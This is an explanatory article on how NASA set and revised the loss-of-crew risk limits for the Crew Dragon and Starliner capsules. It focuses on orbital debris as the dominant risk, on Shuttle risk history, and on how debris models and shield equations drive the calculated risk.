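# Orbital debris and the loss-of-crew targets for space station crew vehicles

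## Crew capsules, debris and the probability of losing a crew

Loss of crew (LOC) is NASA's term for the death or permanent disability of one or more people aboard a spacecraft. Before a new vehicle enters regular service, engineers estimate the probability of LOC on a single mission and write it as "1 in N", where a larger N means a safer vehicle. NASA required an estimate no worse than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission by SpaceX's Crew Dragon or Boeing's Starliner, the two commercial capsules meant to carry crews to the International Space Station (ISS). Micrometeoroids and orbital debris (MMOD) contributed most to the estimated risk. These natural particles and human-made fragments strike spacecraft at several kilometres per second or more, and they can hit a capsule at any time during the months it is docked at the station.

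Both capsules were developed under the Commercial Crew Program, through which NASA pays private companies to develop crew vehicles and then buys rides on them. The program began in 2010. NASA retired the Space Shuttle a year later, after which American astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Each company designs, owns and operates its own vehicle. NASA sets the safety requirements and certifies each vehicle once it accepts the evidence that they have been met.

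NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, and the capsule had completed 12 crewed missions by the end of June 2026, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, an audit summary from NASA's Office of Inspector General. The auditors did not expect NASA to certify Starliner before 2027. Starliner has carried a crew once, in June 2024, and problems on that flight led NASA to bring the two astronauts home in a Dragon (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*).

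### What a figure of 1 in 270 measures

The estimated probability of losing a crew comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident scenarios, gives each a probability and adds them up. An analyst starts with an event, such as a parachute that fails to open, an engine that shuts down early or a particle that pierces the heat shield, and works out how often it would end in a death or a disabling injury. Suppose, with invented figures, that a particle pierces the heat shield on 1 mission in 300, and that half of such holes would destroy the capsule on its way down. That scenario adds 1 in 600 to the total. Some inputs come from hardware tests and others from further models, such as NASA's model of the debris population. Because the probabilities are added, a single large one can make up most of the total, while halving a risk of 1 in 10,000 barely changes a total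 of 1 in 270.

NASA divided the total allowed risk among the parts of a mission, according to the *Annual Report for 2017* (2018) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created to advise NASA. The vehicle alone had to reach 1 in 200, and NASA counted on measures taken in flight, such as inspecting the docked capsule, to improve that to 1 in 270. Launch and re-entry together had a limit of 1 in 500. Subtracting that 0.2% from the vehicle's 0.5% leaves 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, for everything that can go wrong in orbit. NASA intended these limits to make the capsules' calculated risk significantly lower than the Shuttle's.

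Too few missions have flown for anyone to have obtained the figure of 1 in 270 by counting accidents. A run of 12 missions without a loss would happen about 96% of the time if the true risk were exactly 1 in 270 per mission, and still about 54% of the time if it were 1 in 20. Crew Dragon's record up to mid-2026 is therefore compatible with a risk more than ten times what the requirement allows. To establish a risk of 1 in 270 from flights alone, with 95% confidence, NASA would need about 800 consecutive missions without a loss.

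The result also depends on analysts' choices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that different NASA officials planned to assess the same capsules with different versions of the debris model, and that only some would count inspections in orbit as reducing the risk. According to GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), the same capsule could therefore meet one office's limit and miss another's.

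For reasons like these, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned against treating PRA values as an absolute measure of the risk in operation. New crew vehicles are unusual and have little test data, so the uncertainties are large. The panel thought PRA was most useful for finding the biggest risks, which engineers can then reduce by redesign, testing or other controls. An error of a factor of two in the estimated debris risk can decide whether a vehicle meets its loss-of-crew target, but the estimate may still correctly identify debris as the risk to work on.

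### Meteoroids, debris and the importance of size

Micrometeoroids are small grains of rock and metal that orbit the Sun. They hit spacecraft near the Earth at 11 to 72 km/s, averaging 22 to 23 km/s. Orbital debris is material people have left in orbit around the Earth, from dead satellites and spent rocket stages to explosion fragments and flakes of paint. The station moves at nearly 8 km/s and debris on crossing orbits moves about as fast, so they can collide at up to 16 km/s. *Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris (MMOD) Risk Overview* (Christiansen, 2014), a briefing from NASA's Johnson Space Center, gave 9 to 10 km/s as the average impact speed for debris at the station.

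Debris is slower than meteoroids but generally denser, according to NASA's impact specialists, and some of it is steel. In *Risk from Orbital Debris*, Liou (2020), then NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, estimated that debris poses about twice as much risk as meteoroids at the station's altitude.

A crew's options for dealing with a piece of debris depend on its size. The Space Surveillance Network, a US military system of over 30 ground-based radars and telescopes, can track objects of about 10 cm and more. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) describes how NASA uses the network's data to move the station out of their way. The NASA Orbital Debris Program Office's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) reports about 50,000 trackable objects in orbit. These objects can destroy a spacecraft, but they are few compared with the smaller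 pieces, and Liou estimated that avoiding them addresses less than 1% of the debris impact risk.

Pieces between about 1 and 10 cm are too small for the network to track reliably and mostly too large for any shield to stop. According to NASA, the station's best shields, which were also the best anyone had flown, stop a particle 1.3 cm across under typical impact conditions. NASA OIG gives a limit of 3 cm but does not specify a speed or material, so the smaller figure is the better guide. Universities and companies are developing ways to track objects of 5 to 10 cm, though in 2024 NASA was not yet using their data to protect the station. Liou counted about 500,000 objects of 1 cm or larger. A crew's only protection against most of these is that space is large, so any one of them is unlikely to hit.

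About 100 million pieces of debris around a millimetre across are in orbit, some 2,000 for every trackable object. Shields exist mainly to protect against debris of this size, and many of the hits do no harm. *Micro-Meteoroid and Orbital Debris (MMOD) Protection Overview*, by Christiansen, Lear and Hyde, describes a fabric cover 2 m across that spent 1.63 years on the outside of the station. After it returned to Earth, inspectors found 26 impact marks on it, and the widest hole measured 1 mm. But there are so many of these particles that some will hit a weak spot, and the NASA Orbital Debris Program Office considers them the most likely to penetrate a spacecraft in low Earth orbit and end its mission.

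These particles are dangerous because of their speed. An aluminium sphere 3 mm wide weighs about 0.04 g. At 10 km/s it carries about 2,000 joules, comparable to a rifle bullet, and releases that energy over an area a few millimetres across. By Christiansen's rule of thumb for solid metal, an aluminium sphere at 7 km/s goes through an aluminium plate four times as thick as the sphere is wide, or 12 mm for this particle. Shields with several spaced layers protect much better for their weight, but visiting vehicles have less capable shielding than the front and sides of the station.

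A particle that makes a small hole in a propellant tank or damages a battery can end a mission even if the rest of the capsule stays intact. Damage to the thermal protection, meaning the heat shield on the capsule's base and the lighter covering around its sides, can lead to the loss of the vehicle during re-entry. Christiansen rated the impact risk to this material as high for Soyuz and the commercial vehicles for this reason. Such damage can also be hard to notice, because a pit in the heat shield doesn't let air out and set off an alarm as a hole in the cabin wall does. It may have no effect until the capsule enters the atmosphere months later.

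### From launch to re-entry

A capsule reaches orbit within minutes of launch. It then docks at the station and stays there for up to 210 days while its crew lives and works in the station's modules. To return, the crew climbs back in and the capsule undocks, re-enters the atmosphere behind its heat shield, and comes down under parachutes, Dragon into the sea and Starliner onto land.

During those months, the docked capsule is the crew's lifeboat. If the crew cannot isolate a fire, a leak or an impact by closing hatches, the procedure is to go to their vehicles and be ready to leave. Crews have done this as a precaution more than once, including in November 2021, when Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and in June 2024, when a defunct Russian satellite broke apart and the crew sheltered for over an hour. But debris that threatens the station can also hit the capsule.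 A serious hole in it would leave the crew without a safe way home until a replacement arrived, and NASA OIG reports that neither NASA nor its partners keep a spare vehicle ready to launch, because of the cost.

The long stay also raises the debris risk. Christiansen and colleagues explain that the expected number of damaging hits grows in proportion to a vehicle's exposed area and its time in orbit. The risk of an engine failure during ascent, by contrast, is the same whether the crew stays for a week or for seven months. Liou reports that near the end of the Shuttle's career, the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew to an impact was between 1 in 250 and 1 in 300 per mission, on flights of about two weeks. A capsule is a much smaller target, but it stays in orbit about fifteen times as long.

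In January 2018 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported that debris damage had become the dominant contributor to the LOC predictions for both commercial vehicles and for Orion, the capsule NASA was building for flights to the Moon. Debris also accounted for two of the top three safety risks to the station itself. Six months later GAO reported the same ranking for the commercial capsules. Both bodies were describing the output of NASA's models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent analyses would be. GAO cited the program's own analysis, and the panel does not normally carry out detailed technical studies.

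Debris was the dominant risk, and the panel named parachute performance as the other main source of risk on both commercial capsules. It expected both companies to miss the limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry, and it thought meeting the vehicle's overall limit of 1 in 200 would also be difficult.

Orion is on the list, even though it would never spend months at the station, because NASA wanted its early missions to stay close to the Earth for some time to check the equipment, including a life-support system that had never flown. In low orbit a crew could come home quickly if something failed, but the debris risk was higher there than further out. Mission planners had to weigh one danger against the other, and the panel thought they had done a reasonable job.

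## Where the targets of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 270 came from

NASA arrived at the loss-of-crew target of 1 in 270 after estimating the risk of the Space Shuttle and then abandoning a goal of 1 in 1,000 for the Shuttle's successor. The first major Shuttle estimate did not include debris, but ten years later NASA gave debris as its main reason for dropping the 1 in 1,000 goal.

### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

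The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and its crew died on two flights, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. In 1995 the contractor SAIC completed a probabilistic risk assessment of the whole vehicle. SAIC's median estimate of the risk of a catastrophic failure was 1 in 145 per mission, combining 1 in 248 for ascent and 1 in 350 for re-entry. The estimate did not include meteoroids or debris.

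The omission made a large difference, according to *Risk Management Strategy*, a chapter by a National Academies committee that studied the debris risk to the Shuttle. After the 1995 assessment, Shuttle managers set an interim limit of 1 in 200 per mission on the risk of losing a Shuttle to an impact. Adding that much debris risk raises the total from 1 in 145 to 1 in 84. Debris then makes up 42% of the total, more than ascent or re-entry. With means instead of medians, the total rises from 1 in 131 to 1 in 79. These risks are higher because the more pessimistic possibilities pull a mean upwards. NASA later wrote its requirements for the commercial capsules in terms of the mean, so 1 in 79 is the better figure to compare with them.

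The limit of 1 in 200 equaled the worst debris risk that analysts had predicted for any single Shuttle mission up to then, so it would not have stopped any mission they had assessed. Managers also set a limit of 1 in 60 on the risk that an impact would force a crew to come home early. They chose 1 in 60 because an analysis showed that the Shuttle could meet it even in the worst case while docked to the Russian space station Mir, but later missions exceeded the 1 in 60 limit to accommodate the work at Mir.

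The National Academies committee thought NASA had put little effort into debris compared with other dangers. The next largest risk of ending a mission early, a leak of hydrazine fuel, was only about 1 in 1,300. The committee recommended a stricter limit than 1 in 200. It accepted that the older debris estimates might be too high, because until 1995 analysts had assumed that any hole in the underside of the wing's leading edge would destroy the Shuttle. Engineers had since worked out how large a hole the wing could survive in the heat of re-entry. But the committee thought NASA was doing too little whether the true debris risk was 1 in 200 or 1 in 400.

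Bergin reports in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* that, by the end of the program, NASA estimated the Shuttle's overall LOC risk at about 1 in 90. For the 2009 flight to repair the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits in a region with more debris, NASA estimated the risk of losing the Shuttle to an impact at 1 in 185. That is higher than the 1 in 250 to 1 in 300 that Liou gave for Shuttle missions near the end of the program.

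It isn't entirely clear what the Hubble figure of 1 in 185 covered. Bergin first describes it as the risk from impacts on the thermal protection, but then says most of the risk came from the thermal protection and exposed areas such as the radiators, as opposed to the windows. That comparison makes sense only if the analysts had looked at the other areas too, so the figure was probably an estimate for the whole vehicle. If it covered only the thermal protection, the full debris risk was higher than that.

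NASA attached an error factor of 1.35 to the estimate, which gives a range from about 1 in 137 to 1 in 250. This factor reflected uncertainty about the distribution, speed and density of the particles. Uncertainty about how much damage a Shuttle could survive would widen the range further.

### The goal of 1 in 1,000

In 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. Afterwards the head of NASA's Astronaut Office urged managers to limit future vehicles to one projected fatal accident in 1,000 flights, according to Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*. That limit would have made them roughly ten times as safe as the Shuttle.

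A 2005 NASA study suggested that such an improvement might be possible. The study laid out the plan for Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon, whose Orion capsule would also carry crews to the space station. The study's safety chapter, *Risk and Reliability*, concluded that station missions might be at least ten times safer than the Shuttle once the capsule's main propulsion system had matured. It also warned that the first several test missions might be riskier.

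The system could have taken a long time to mature. Nobody had ever flown the planned type of methane engine, and the analysts gave it an 80% chance of working at first. They expected it to take 19 flights to reach its long-term reliability of about 99.7%. Nobody had tried starting a Shuttle main engine in mid-flight either. The analysts gave that a 70% chance of success at first, but expected it to improve within five flights. These are not LOC estimates, because an engine failure does not always kill the crew, but they show that the tenfold improvement applied to a vehicle that had already flown many times.

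The study's list of the ten main sources of risk included new engines, re-entry, crew escape during launch and automated docking, but not debris. NASA's analysts drew up the list mainly for lunar missions, where leaving out debris was reasonable because a crew spends little time in low orbit. But NASA later found that debris was the largest risk to a capsule docked at the station for months. The analysts discussed these long stays as an opportunity to show that an empty capsule still worked after months of inactivity, which a lunar mission would also require.

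Constellation adopted the goal of 1 in 1,000. When its engineers began to work through the hazards to their design, particularly debris, they found that they could not meet that goal and replaced it with 1 in 270. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was sceptical of the new figure, and NASA told the panel that it was the best the agency could come up with. That answer suggests the panel thought 1 in 270 was too lenient.

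This history comes from the minutes of a 2015 panel meeting, which Bergin quotes. The panel heard it from Justin Kerr, who managed the spacecraft office in the Commercial Crew Program. Kerr was recalling events from several years earlier, and his program was relaxing a requirement because of debris at the time of the meeting, so it had some interest in presenting debris as a long-standing problem that was hard to solve. But other evidence supports his account. Fox Business also reports that 1 in 1,000 soon proved technically unachievable, and an earlier manager of the program named debris as the main constraint in 2011.

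A rough calculation supports this. Liou's estimate for the late Shuttle flights is about 0.026% per day in orbit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 over 210 days allows less than 0.0005% per day, even if launch, re-entry and everything else carry no risk. A capsule would have needed a daily impact risk about 55 times lower than the Shuttle's. Its smaller size would have provided part of that reduction, and better protection would have had to provide the rest.

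### A common limit for different vehicles

The panel had been asking NASA for some time to say how much total risk it would accept. In 2006 it complained that NASA had prepared for a recent Shuttle launch by focusing on 2 of the 569 known hazards that could destroy the vehicle, without estimating the overall chance of a catastrophe. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011), a set of slides from NASA's safety office, traces the agency's limits on crew risk to the panel's recommendations.

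The most important of these came in 2009, after NASA revised the rules a vehicle must satisfy before it can carry astronauts. The old rules told developers how to make a design safe, mainly by adding backup systems. The new ones let developers use risk analysis to decide where backups were worth having. The panel approved of the change but said it would work only if everyone agreed on what "sufficiently safe" meant. Otherwise each developer might choose a different standard, which the panel thought would be especially troublesome with vehicles built by private companies. It recommended that NASA state acceptable levels of risk, with confidence intervals, and share them with those companies. It suggested Constellation's existing limits as a possible starting point.

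NASA did much the same when it set up the Commercial Crew Program. It kept Constellation's 1 in 270 "to keep an even playing field", in the words of the minutes that Bergin quotes, so that the companies' capsules would have to be as safe as Constellation's would have been. Every developer faced the same number, but Constellation's engineers had arrived at it by studying the hazards to their own vehicle, and a capsule of another size, with other shields, might not be able to meet it. After further studies, the Commercial Crew Program concluded that its vehicles could not meet it either, again mainly because of debris.

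NASA also adopted a safety threshold, the maximum risk to a crew that it would tolerate. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes this threshold from a goal, the level NASA aims for in the long term. In Groen's summary, a program whose risk falls between the threshold and the goal may proceed but has to keep making its vehicle safer.

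A May 2011 memo set the threshold for station crew missions at 1 in 150, and a program that could not meet it would face a termination review. A vehicle at 1 in 150 would carry 1.8 times the risk allowed by the requirement of 1 in 270, though it would still be safer than the Shuttle at 1 in 90. A capsule at 1 in 200 would therefore miss the requirement but still meet the threshold. NASA's rules also stated that meeting a numerical limit was not enough on its own to show that a vehicle was safe, because the calculation depended on assumptions.

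One of those assumptions is how mature the vehicle is. Groen explains that analysts can estimate the risk for a first flight, for a vehicle in regular operation, or for a fully mature design in which only the uncontrollable risks remain. Past programs had estimated it for the mature design. That estimate leaves out much of a new vehicle's risk, because most of the early danger comes from mistakes nobody has found yet, and many of the resulting accidents are hard to model. A capsule could meet 1 in 270 on this basis and still be much more dangerous on its first few flights.

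Assuming a mature vehicle also makes debris appear more important. Engineers find and correct design faults as they gain experience, but their experience doesn't reduce the number of particles in orbit. An estimate for a mature vehicle therefore leaves out much of the risk from undiscovered faults but includes nearly all of the risk from debris. This may partly explain why debris dominates LOC estimates.

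### How NASA divided the risk

Sources disagree about how much of the 1 in 270 NASA set aside for launch and re-entry. In a 2011 interview with *Air & Space* magazine, part of which Boing Boing republished, program manager Ed Mango gave separate limits of 1 in 500 for ascent and 1 in 500 for re-entry. These add up to 1 in 250, so a capsule that only just met both limits would miss the 1 in 270 target even without any risk in orbit. But in January 2018, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel described 1 in 500 as the limit for both phases combined.

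The panel's version was correct, at least from March 2015. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) applies the limit of 1 in 500 to the "combined ascent and entry phases". NASA may have had separate limits in 2011 and merged them later, or Mango may have misspoken. The interviewer had asked about a requirement of 1 in 1,000, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 on each phase would add up to 1 in 500.

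Mango wanted separate limits so that a company could not use a very safe launch to justify weaker protection during re-entry. Under a combined limit, a capsule with a risk of 1 in 2,500 on ascent could, for example, have a risk of 1 in 625 on re-entry and still comply.

NASA let the companies count launch escape systems towards the LOC limits. If a rocket fails and the capsule carries its crew away safely, only the mission is lost, and NASA's separate limit for that was much looser, at 1 in 55. A crew that leaves the station in a capsule with a hole in its heat shield has no comparable way to escape. For this reason, NASA treated the loss of a vehicle as the loss of its crew, Mango explained in the interview that Boing Boing republished.

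In March 2015, NASA changed the companies' requirements to set a limit of 1 in 200 for the vehicle alone, relying on measures taken in flight to reach 1 in 270. The table subtracts the 0.2% for launch and re-entry from each overall limit to show how much risk remains for everything that can go wrong in orbit.

| Limit for the whole mission | Total risk | Remaining for orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 (threshold) | 0.667% | 0.467%, or 1 in 214 |
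| 1 in 200 (vehicle alone) | 0.500% | 0.300%, or 1 in 333 |
| 1 in 270 (requirement) | 0.370% | 0.170%, or 1 in 587 |

The change from 1 in 270 to 1 in 200 raised the total risk allowed to the vehicle by 35%. Because the limit for launch and re-entry stayed the same, the risk allowed in orbit rose by 76%. The change therefore helped the companies in the phase of flight where debris was the problem. According to NASA's record of revisions, it was meant to make the LOC value measure the design's robustness to debris.

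Even the looser limit, 1 in 333 over 210 days, was demanding. It works out to a daily risk about one eighteenth of the Shuttle's daily risk from debris, and it includes every other failure in orbit as well as debris. For the limit of 1 in 587, the daily risk is about one thirty-second of the Shuttle's.

By the table's figures, if a capsule only just met the limits of 1 in 200 and 1 in 500, NASA would need measures in flight to remove 0.13 percentage points of risk, or 43% of all the risk in orbit, to bring the mission to 1 in 270. Part of the risk in orbit comes from equipment failures that inspection for impact damage cannot prevent, so the measures would have to remove more than 43% of the debris risk.

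### Whether NASA relaxed the requirement

According to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*, the companies' 2014 contracts included a stricter requirement of 1 in 270 or better, and NASA loosened it for the vehicle in 2015 after concluding that the companies could not meet it. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) lists no further change to the loss-of-crew value up to September 2017.

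NASA set the new limit because it thought a design requirement should cover only what the company can control. SpaceX and Boeing could choose their shields, but they could not decide whether the station's crew would inspect the capsule, which port it would use or how long it would stay. A separate limit for the vehicle let NASA judge the design without crediting a company for work that somebody else would do.

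This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but in 2015 NASA had not yet decided how to do its part. The minutes that Bergin quotes record a commitment to find measures that would close the gap. The candidates were inspection by spacewalk or robotic arm, a better choice of docking port and a shorter time in orbit. The panel warned that some of these, such as spacewalks, carry their own risks, which NASA would have to subtract from any benefit. It was still satisfied that NASA was working in an orderly way, and it stressed that 1 in 270 remained the requirement for the mission.

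NASA relaxed the requirement on the companies but kept the one on the mission. Whether this put the crew at greater risk depended on how well the in-flight measures worked. If those measures removed less risk than NASA hoped, a capsule could meet its limit of 1 in 200 while the mission missed its target of 1 in 270.

### An ambition limited by debris

NASA wanted a large improvement on the Shuttle, whose risk of losing its crew was about 1 in 90. It originally sought a tenfold improvement but settled for 1 in 270, a threefold one, because its engineers thought that was the best they could do against debris. The exact factor of three may be a coincidence, since the Shuttle figure was approximate. NASA also meant the limits to push the companies to work on the most dangerous parts of their designs, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

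When later studies found that the commercial capsules could not meet 1 in 270, NASA kept the number as the target for the mission and took on part of the work of reaching it. If the number had been only an estimate of what was feasible, NASA would have had good reason to replace it. NASA had set a separate threshold of 1 in 150 for the point where a mission becomes too dangerous to fly.

The part of the number based on what was feasible also depended on how much debris Constellation's engineers believed was in orbit. If NASA's debris model changes, a capsule's calculated risk changes even if the capsule does not, while the requirement stays at 1 in 270. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had this kind of problem in mind when it urged NASA to consider the reasoning and environments behind the original requirements before making its final decision on either capsule.

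## How the debris risk is calculated, and how a new model changed it

While Orion was part of Constellation, its engineers estimated the debris risk with ORDEM 2000, a version of NASA's Orbital Debris Engineering Model. The model estimates flux, the number of particles above a given size that cross a square metre in a year. NASA replaced ORDEM 2000 with ORDEM 3.0 in 2014, when SpaceX and Boeing were already designing their capsules to a loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270. GAO reported that the new version made the limit harder to meet, although neither the capsules nor the debris had changed.

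### From particles to a probability

Analysts use ORDEM to model debris and a separate model from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for meteoroids. For a given orbit, each model gives the flux by size, speed and direction. Most debris hits a spacecraft in a roughly circular orbit from a nearly horizontal direction, while meteoroids can come from any direction that the Earth does not block. When NASA checks its software on a simple cube in orbit, the face turned away from the Earth receives less than 1% of the cube's debris hits but about a quarter of its meteoroid hits.

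A program called Bumper combines these models with the shape of the vehicle. NASA has used it since 1990 and released the third version in 2014. *Bumper 3 Update for IADC Protection Manual* (Christiansen, Nagy and Hyde, 2016) describes the procedure. An analyst divides the vehicle's surface into small elements and assigns each one a type of protection. The space station's model has over a million elements and nearly 1,000 types of shield. For each element, Bumper excludes the directions from which another part of the vehicle blocks incoming particles. For each remaining direction, it calculates the particles' speeds and impact angle and finds the smallest particle that would defeat the protection. It then uses the flux of particles at least that large to calculate the expected number of failures.

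The engineers who assessed Orion for a 210-day station mission modeled the spacecraft with about 86,000 elements in 480 regions. Their software could only process surfaces, so they had to project tanks and other equipment inside the vehicle onto its outer skin (Bohl, Miller and colleagues, *Orion Spacecraft MMOD Protection Design and Assessment*).

Engineers also have to define failure for each component. For the heat-resistant tiles around Orion's sides, they set a maximum pit depth based on studies of re-entry heating and counted any deeper pit as a failure. These tiles contributed more to the risk than any other part, and the result for the whole vehicle was quite sensitive to the chosen depth. Two teams using the same debris model for the same capsule could therefore get different probabilities if one thought the tiles could survive a slightly deeper pit.

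Bumper adds up the expected failures over all the elements. For a single surface, the expected number N is the critical flux (the flux of particles large enough to cause a failure) multiplied by the exposed area and the time in orbit. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−N), assuming that hits happen independently at a known average rate. When N is small, the probability is almost equal to N, so an N of 0.0017 gives a probability of 0.17%. The difference matters only when failures are common, as on the benchmark cube, where the expected number of debris penetrations for a single wall is 0.53 and the probability of at least one is 41%.

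### The particle that just defeats a shield

A shield's ballistic limit is the particle size at which it just fails. The limit depends on the particle's speed, angle and density, so engineers fire projectiles at samples of the shield and fit an equation to the results. The simplest spaced design, the Whipple shield, has a thin outer sheet some distance in front of the wall it protects. The sheet breaks up the particle, and the fragments spread out before they reach the wall.

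For aluminium Whipple shields, NASA uses a modified version of an equation from the Apollo program. When the particle's speed perpendicular to the shield is at least 7 km/s, the ballistic limit is:

d = 3.918 × t^(2/3) × S^(1/3) × (σ/70)^(1/3) ÷ [ρp^(1/3) × ρs^(1/9) × (V cos θ)^(2/3)]

- d is the particle's diameter in centimetres.
- t is the thickness of the rear wall, and S is the gap between the sheet and the wall, both in centimetres.
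- σ is the yield strength of the rear wall, in thousands of pounds per square inch.
- ρp and ρs are the densities of the particle and the outer sheet, in grams per cubic centimetre.
- V is the speed in kilometres per second, and θ is the angle between the particle's path and a line perpendicular to the shield.

With these powers, doubling the thickness of the rear wall increases the ballistic limit by 59%, and doubling the gap increases it by 26%. The equation omits the thickness of the outer sheet because it assumes the sheet is thick enough to break up the particle.

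For example, a shield might have a 3 mm rear wall with a strength of 40, placed 10 cm behind a 1.5 mm sheet. An aluminium particle that hits it head-on at 9 km/s has to be about 4.6 mm across to get through, but a steel particle only has to be 3.3 mm across.

Below 3 km/s the particle passes through the outer sheet in one piece, and NASA uses a different equation. That equation shows that a 2.3 mm aluminium particle can defeat the same shield at 3 km/s. At 7 km/s the particle would have to be about 5.5 mm. A slow particle can therefore be more dangerous than a faster one of the same size, because the shield works by making the particle break up. Between 3 and 7 km/s, where the breakup is only partial, engineers draw a straight line between the two results.

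Most laboratory guns cannot reach speeds well above 7 km/s. Debris hits the station at an average of 9 to 10 km/s, so analysts have to extrapolate from slower tests. Miller (2024) used computer simulations of impacts to evaluate and refine the equations for different shields, particle materials, speeds and angles.

### What happens when the flux doubles

This example uses invented round figures. Suppose that 40 square metres of a capsule are exposed for 210 days, every critical impact kills the crew, and nothing else can go wrong in orbit. Area multiplied by time is 23 square metre-years. If the risk from launch and re-entry is 1 in 500, a mission that just meets the 1 in 270 target can have a risk of 0.0017 in orbit. Dividing this by 23 gives a permitted critical flux of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per square metre per year, or one critical particle on each square metre every 13,500 years.

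If a new model doubles the flux, the risk in orbit rises to 0.0034, and the risk for the whole mission rises from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 185 with no change in hardware. If the company then halves the risk of launch and re-entry, to 1 in 1,000, the mission risk falls only to about 1 in 227. To get back to 1 in 270 this way, the company would have to cut the launch and re-entry risk to about 1 in 3,400.

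A new version of ORDEM changes only the debris flux, however. If debris poses twice as much risk as meteoroids, as Liou estimated for the station's altitude, then doubling the debris flux raises the total flux by two thirds, and the mission's risk rises to about 1 in 207.

Better protection is a more promising response, because particles become much rarer as they get larger. In ORDEM 3.0's figures for the benchmark cube, particles between 0.1 mm and 1 cm become about 1,600 times rarer, on average, with each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a shield that stops particles 24% larger than before can offset a doubling of the flux. By the equation for Whipple shields, stopping these larger particles requires a rear wall almost 40% thicker or a gap nearly twice as wide.

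### What changed in 2014

NASA announced the release of ORDEM 3.0 in February 2014 (*Program Announcement*, 2014). GAO attributes the difficulty partly to three changes from the earlier model. ORDEM 3.0 covers a wider range of orbits and a wider range of debris sizes, and it classifies debris by material density.

The new model's larger span of orbits probably mattered least. ORDEM 3.0 reaches up to about 40,000 km, so engineers can use it to assess satellites in much higher orbits (Matney, Vavrin and colleagues, 2025, *ORDEM 4.0*). Extending a model upwards does not by itself add particles at the station's altitude of about 400 km. In most orbits, ORDEM 3.0 covers debris from 10 micrometres to more than 1 m in size (Krisko, *The New NASA Orbital Debris Engineering Model ORDEM 3.0*). NASA also had many more hours of measurements to build the new model from.

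Matney and colleagues consider density the most significant addition to ORDEM 3.0. According to *ORDEM 3.0 and the Risk of High-Density Debris* (Matney, 2014), earlier versions classified debris by size alone, so analysts had to assume a density. For the benchmark cube they used 2.8 g/cm³, which is typical of aluminium. ORDEM 3.0 separates fragments into low-density material such as plastic, medium-density material such as aluminium, and high-density material such as steel. It has two further groups for intact objects and for droplets of sodium-potassium coolant.

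Steel has a density of about 7.9 g/cm³, so a steel particle has 2.8 times the mass of an aluminium one of the same size, and 2.8 times the energy at the same speed. In the example above, the higher density reduced the ballistic limit from 4.6 to 3.3 mm. Particles become more common so quickly at smaller sizes that about three times as many could defeat the shield if all debris were steel. The real effect is smaller because only some debris is steel.

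NASA's benchmark results complicate this explanation. Christiansen and colleagues ran Bumper on the cube with both versions of ORDEM. The table gives the expected number of penetrations more than 1 mm deep.

| Part of the cube | ORDEM 2000 | ORDEM 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front face | 0.052 | 0.094 | 81% more |
| Right-hand face | 0.148 | 0.040 | 73% fewer |
| Whole cube | 0.345 | 0.174 | 49% fewer |

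ORDEM 3.0 nearly doubled the calculated risk to the front of the cube but greatly reduced it at the sides, and the risk to the cube as a whole fell. The expected number of penetrations of a double wall also fell by about half. Some of the difference may come from the years the analysts chose for each model. Even so, the update did not raise the calculated risk for every spacecraft.

They do not contradict GAO, because a capsule differs from a cube. It has tiles and propellant tanks instead of plain aluminium walls, the station shelters parts of it, and its result depends on which way its weakest surfaces face. GAO's account concerned the actual capsules and drew on the program assessing them, so it is better evidence about those capsules than the benchmark is. But GAO did not say how much the new model changed their LOC values. The doubling in the example above shows only how sensitive the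 mission's result is to the flux.

The change of model also affects how much we can infer from Constellation's experience. The program limited Orion's risk of losing its crew to impacts on a station mission to 1 in 800, and Bohl and colleagues, using ORDEM 2000, reported that their design met the program's requirements. With ORDEM 3.0, the same design's calculated risk might have been above the limit or further below it, depending on where its vulnerable parts were.

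NASA relaxed the limit for the vehicle about a year after the new model's release, and the model may also have contributed to that decision. It cannot have been the whole reason, since debris was already the main constraint in 2011.

### A comparison with the European model

The European Space Agency (ESA) has its own debris model, MASTER. In the 2015 issue of Orbital Debris Quarterly News that opens with *Recent Breakup of a DMSP Satellite*, NASA and ESA specialists compared ORDEM 3.0 with MASTER-2009 for the year 2014. In the station's orbit, the two models agree well on objects 1 m across, which radars can track. MASTER gives a higher flux at 10 cm, and ESA includes some presumed breakups that are missing from the US catalogue. As particle size falls from 1 cm to 1 mm, ORDEM's flux overtakes MASTER's.

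Which model predicts more penetrations therefore depends on the shield. An older version of MASTER predicted less than a third as many penetrations of the cube's single wall as ORDEM 3.0, but nearly five times as many of its double wall, which only larger particles can penetrate. For tiles that a millimetre-sized particle can damage, ORDEM is probably the more cautious choice.

The two agencies also disagree about where small debris comes from. In MASTER, one of the main sources of debris between 1 mm and 1 cm is slag, the solid residue that some rocket motors throw out as they burn. NASA's radar measurements showed no major population of slag. Aluminium oxide, which these motors produce, made up only 2% of the particles that NASA identified from impacts on Shuttle windows between 1992 and 2011.

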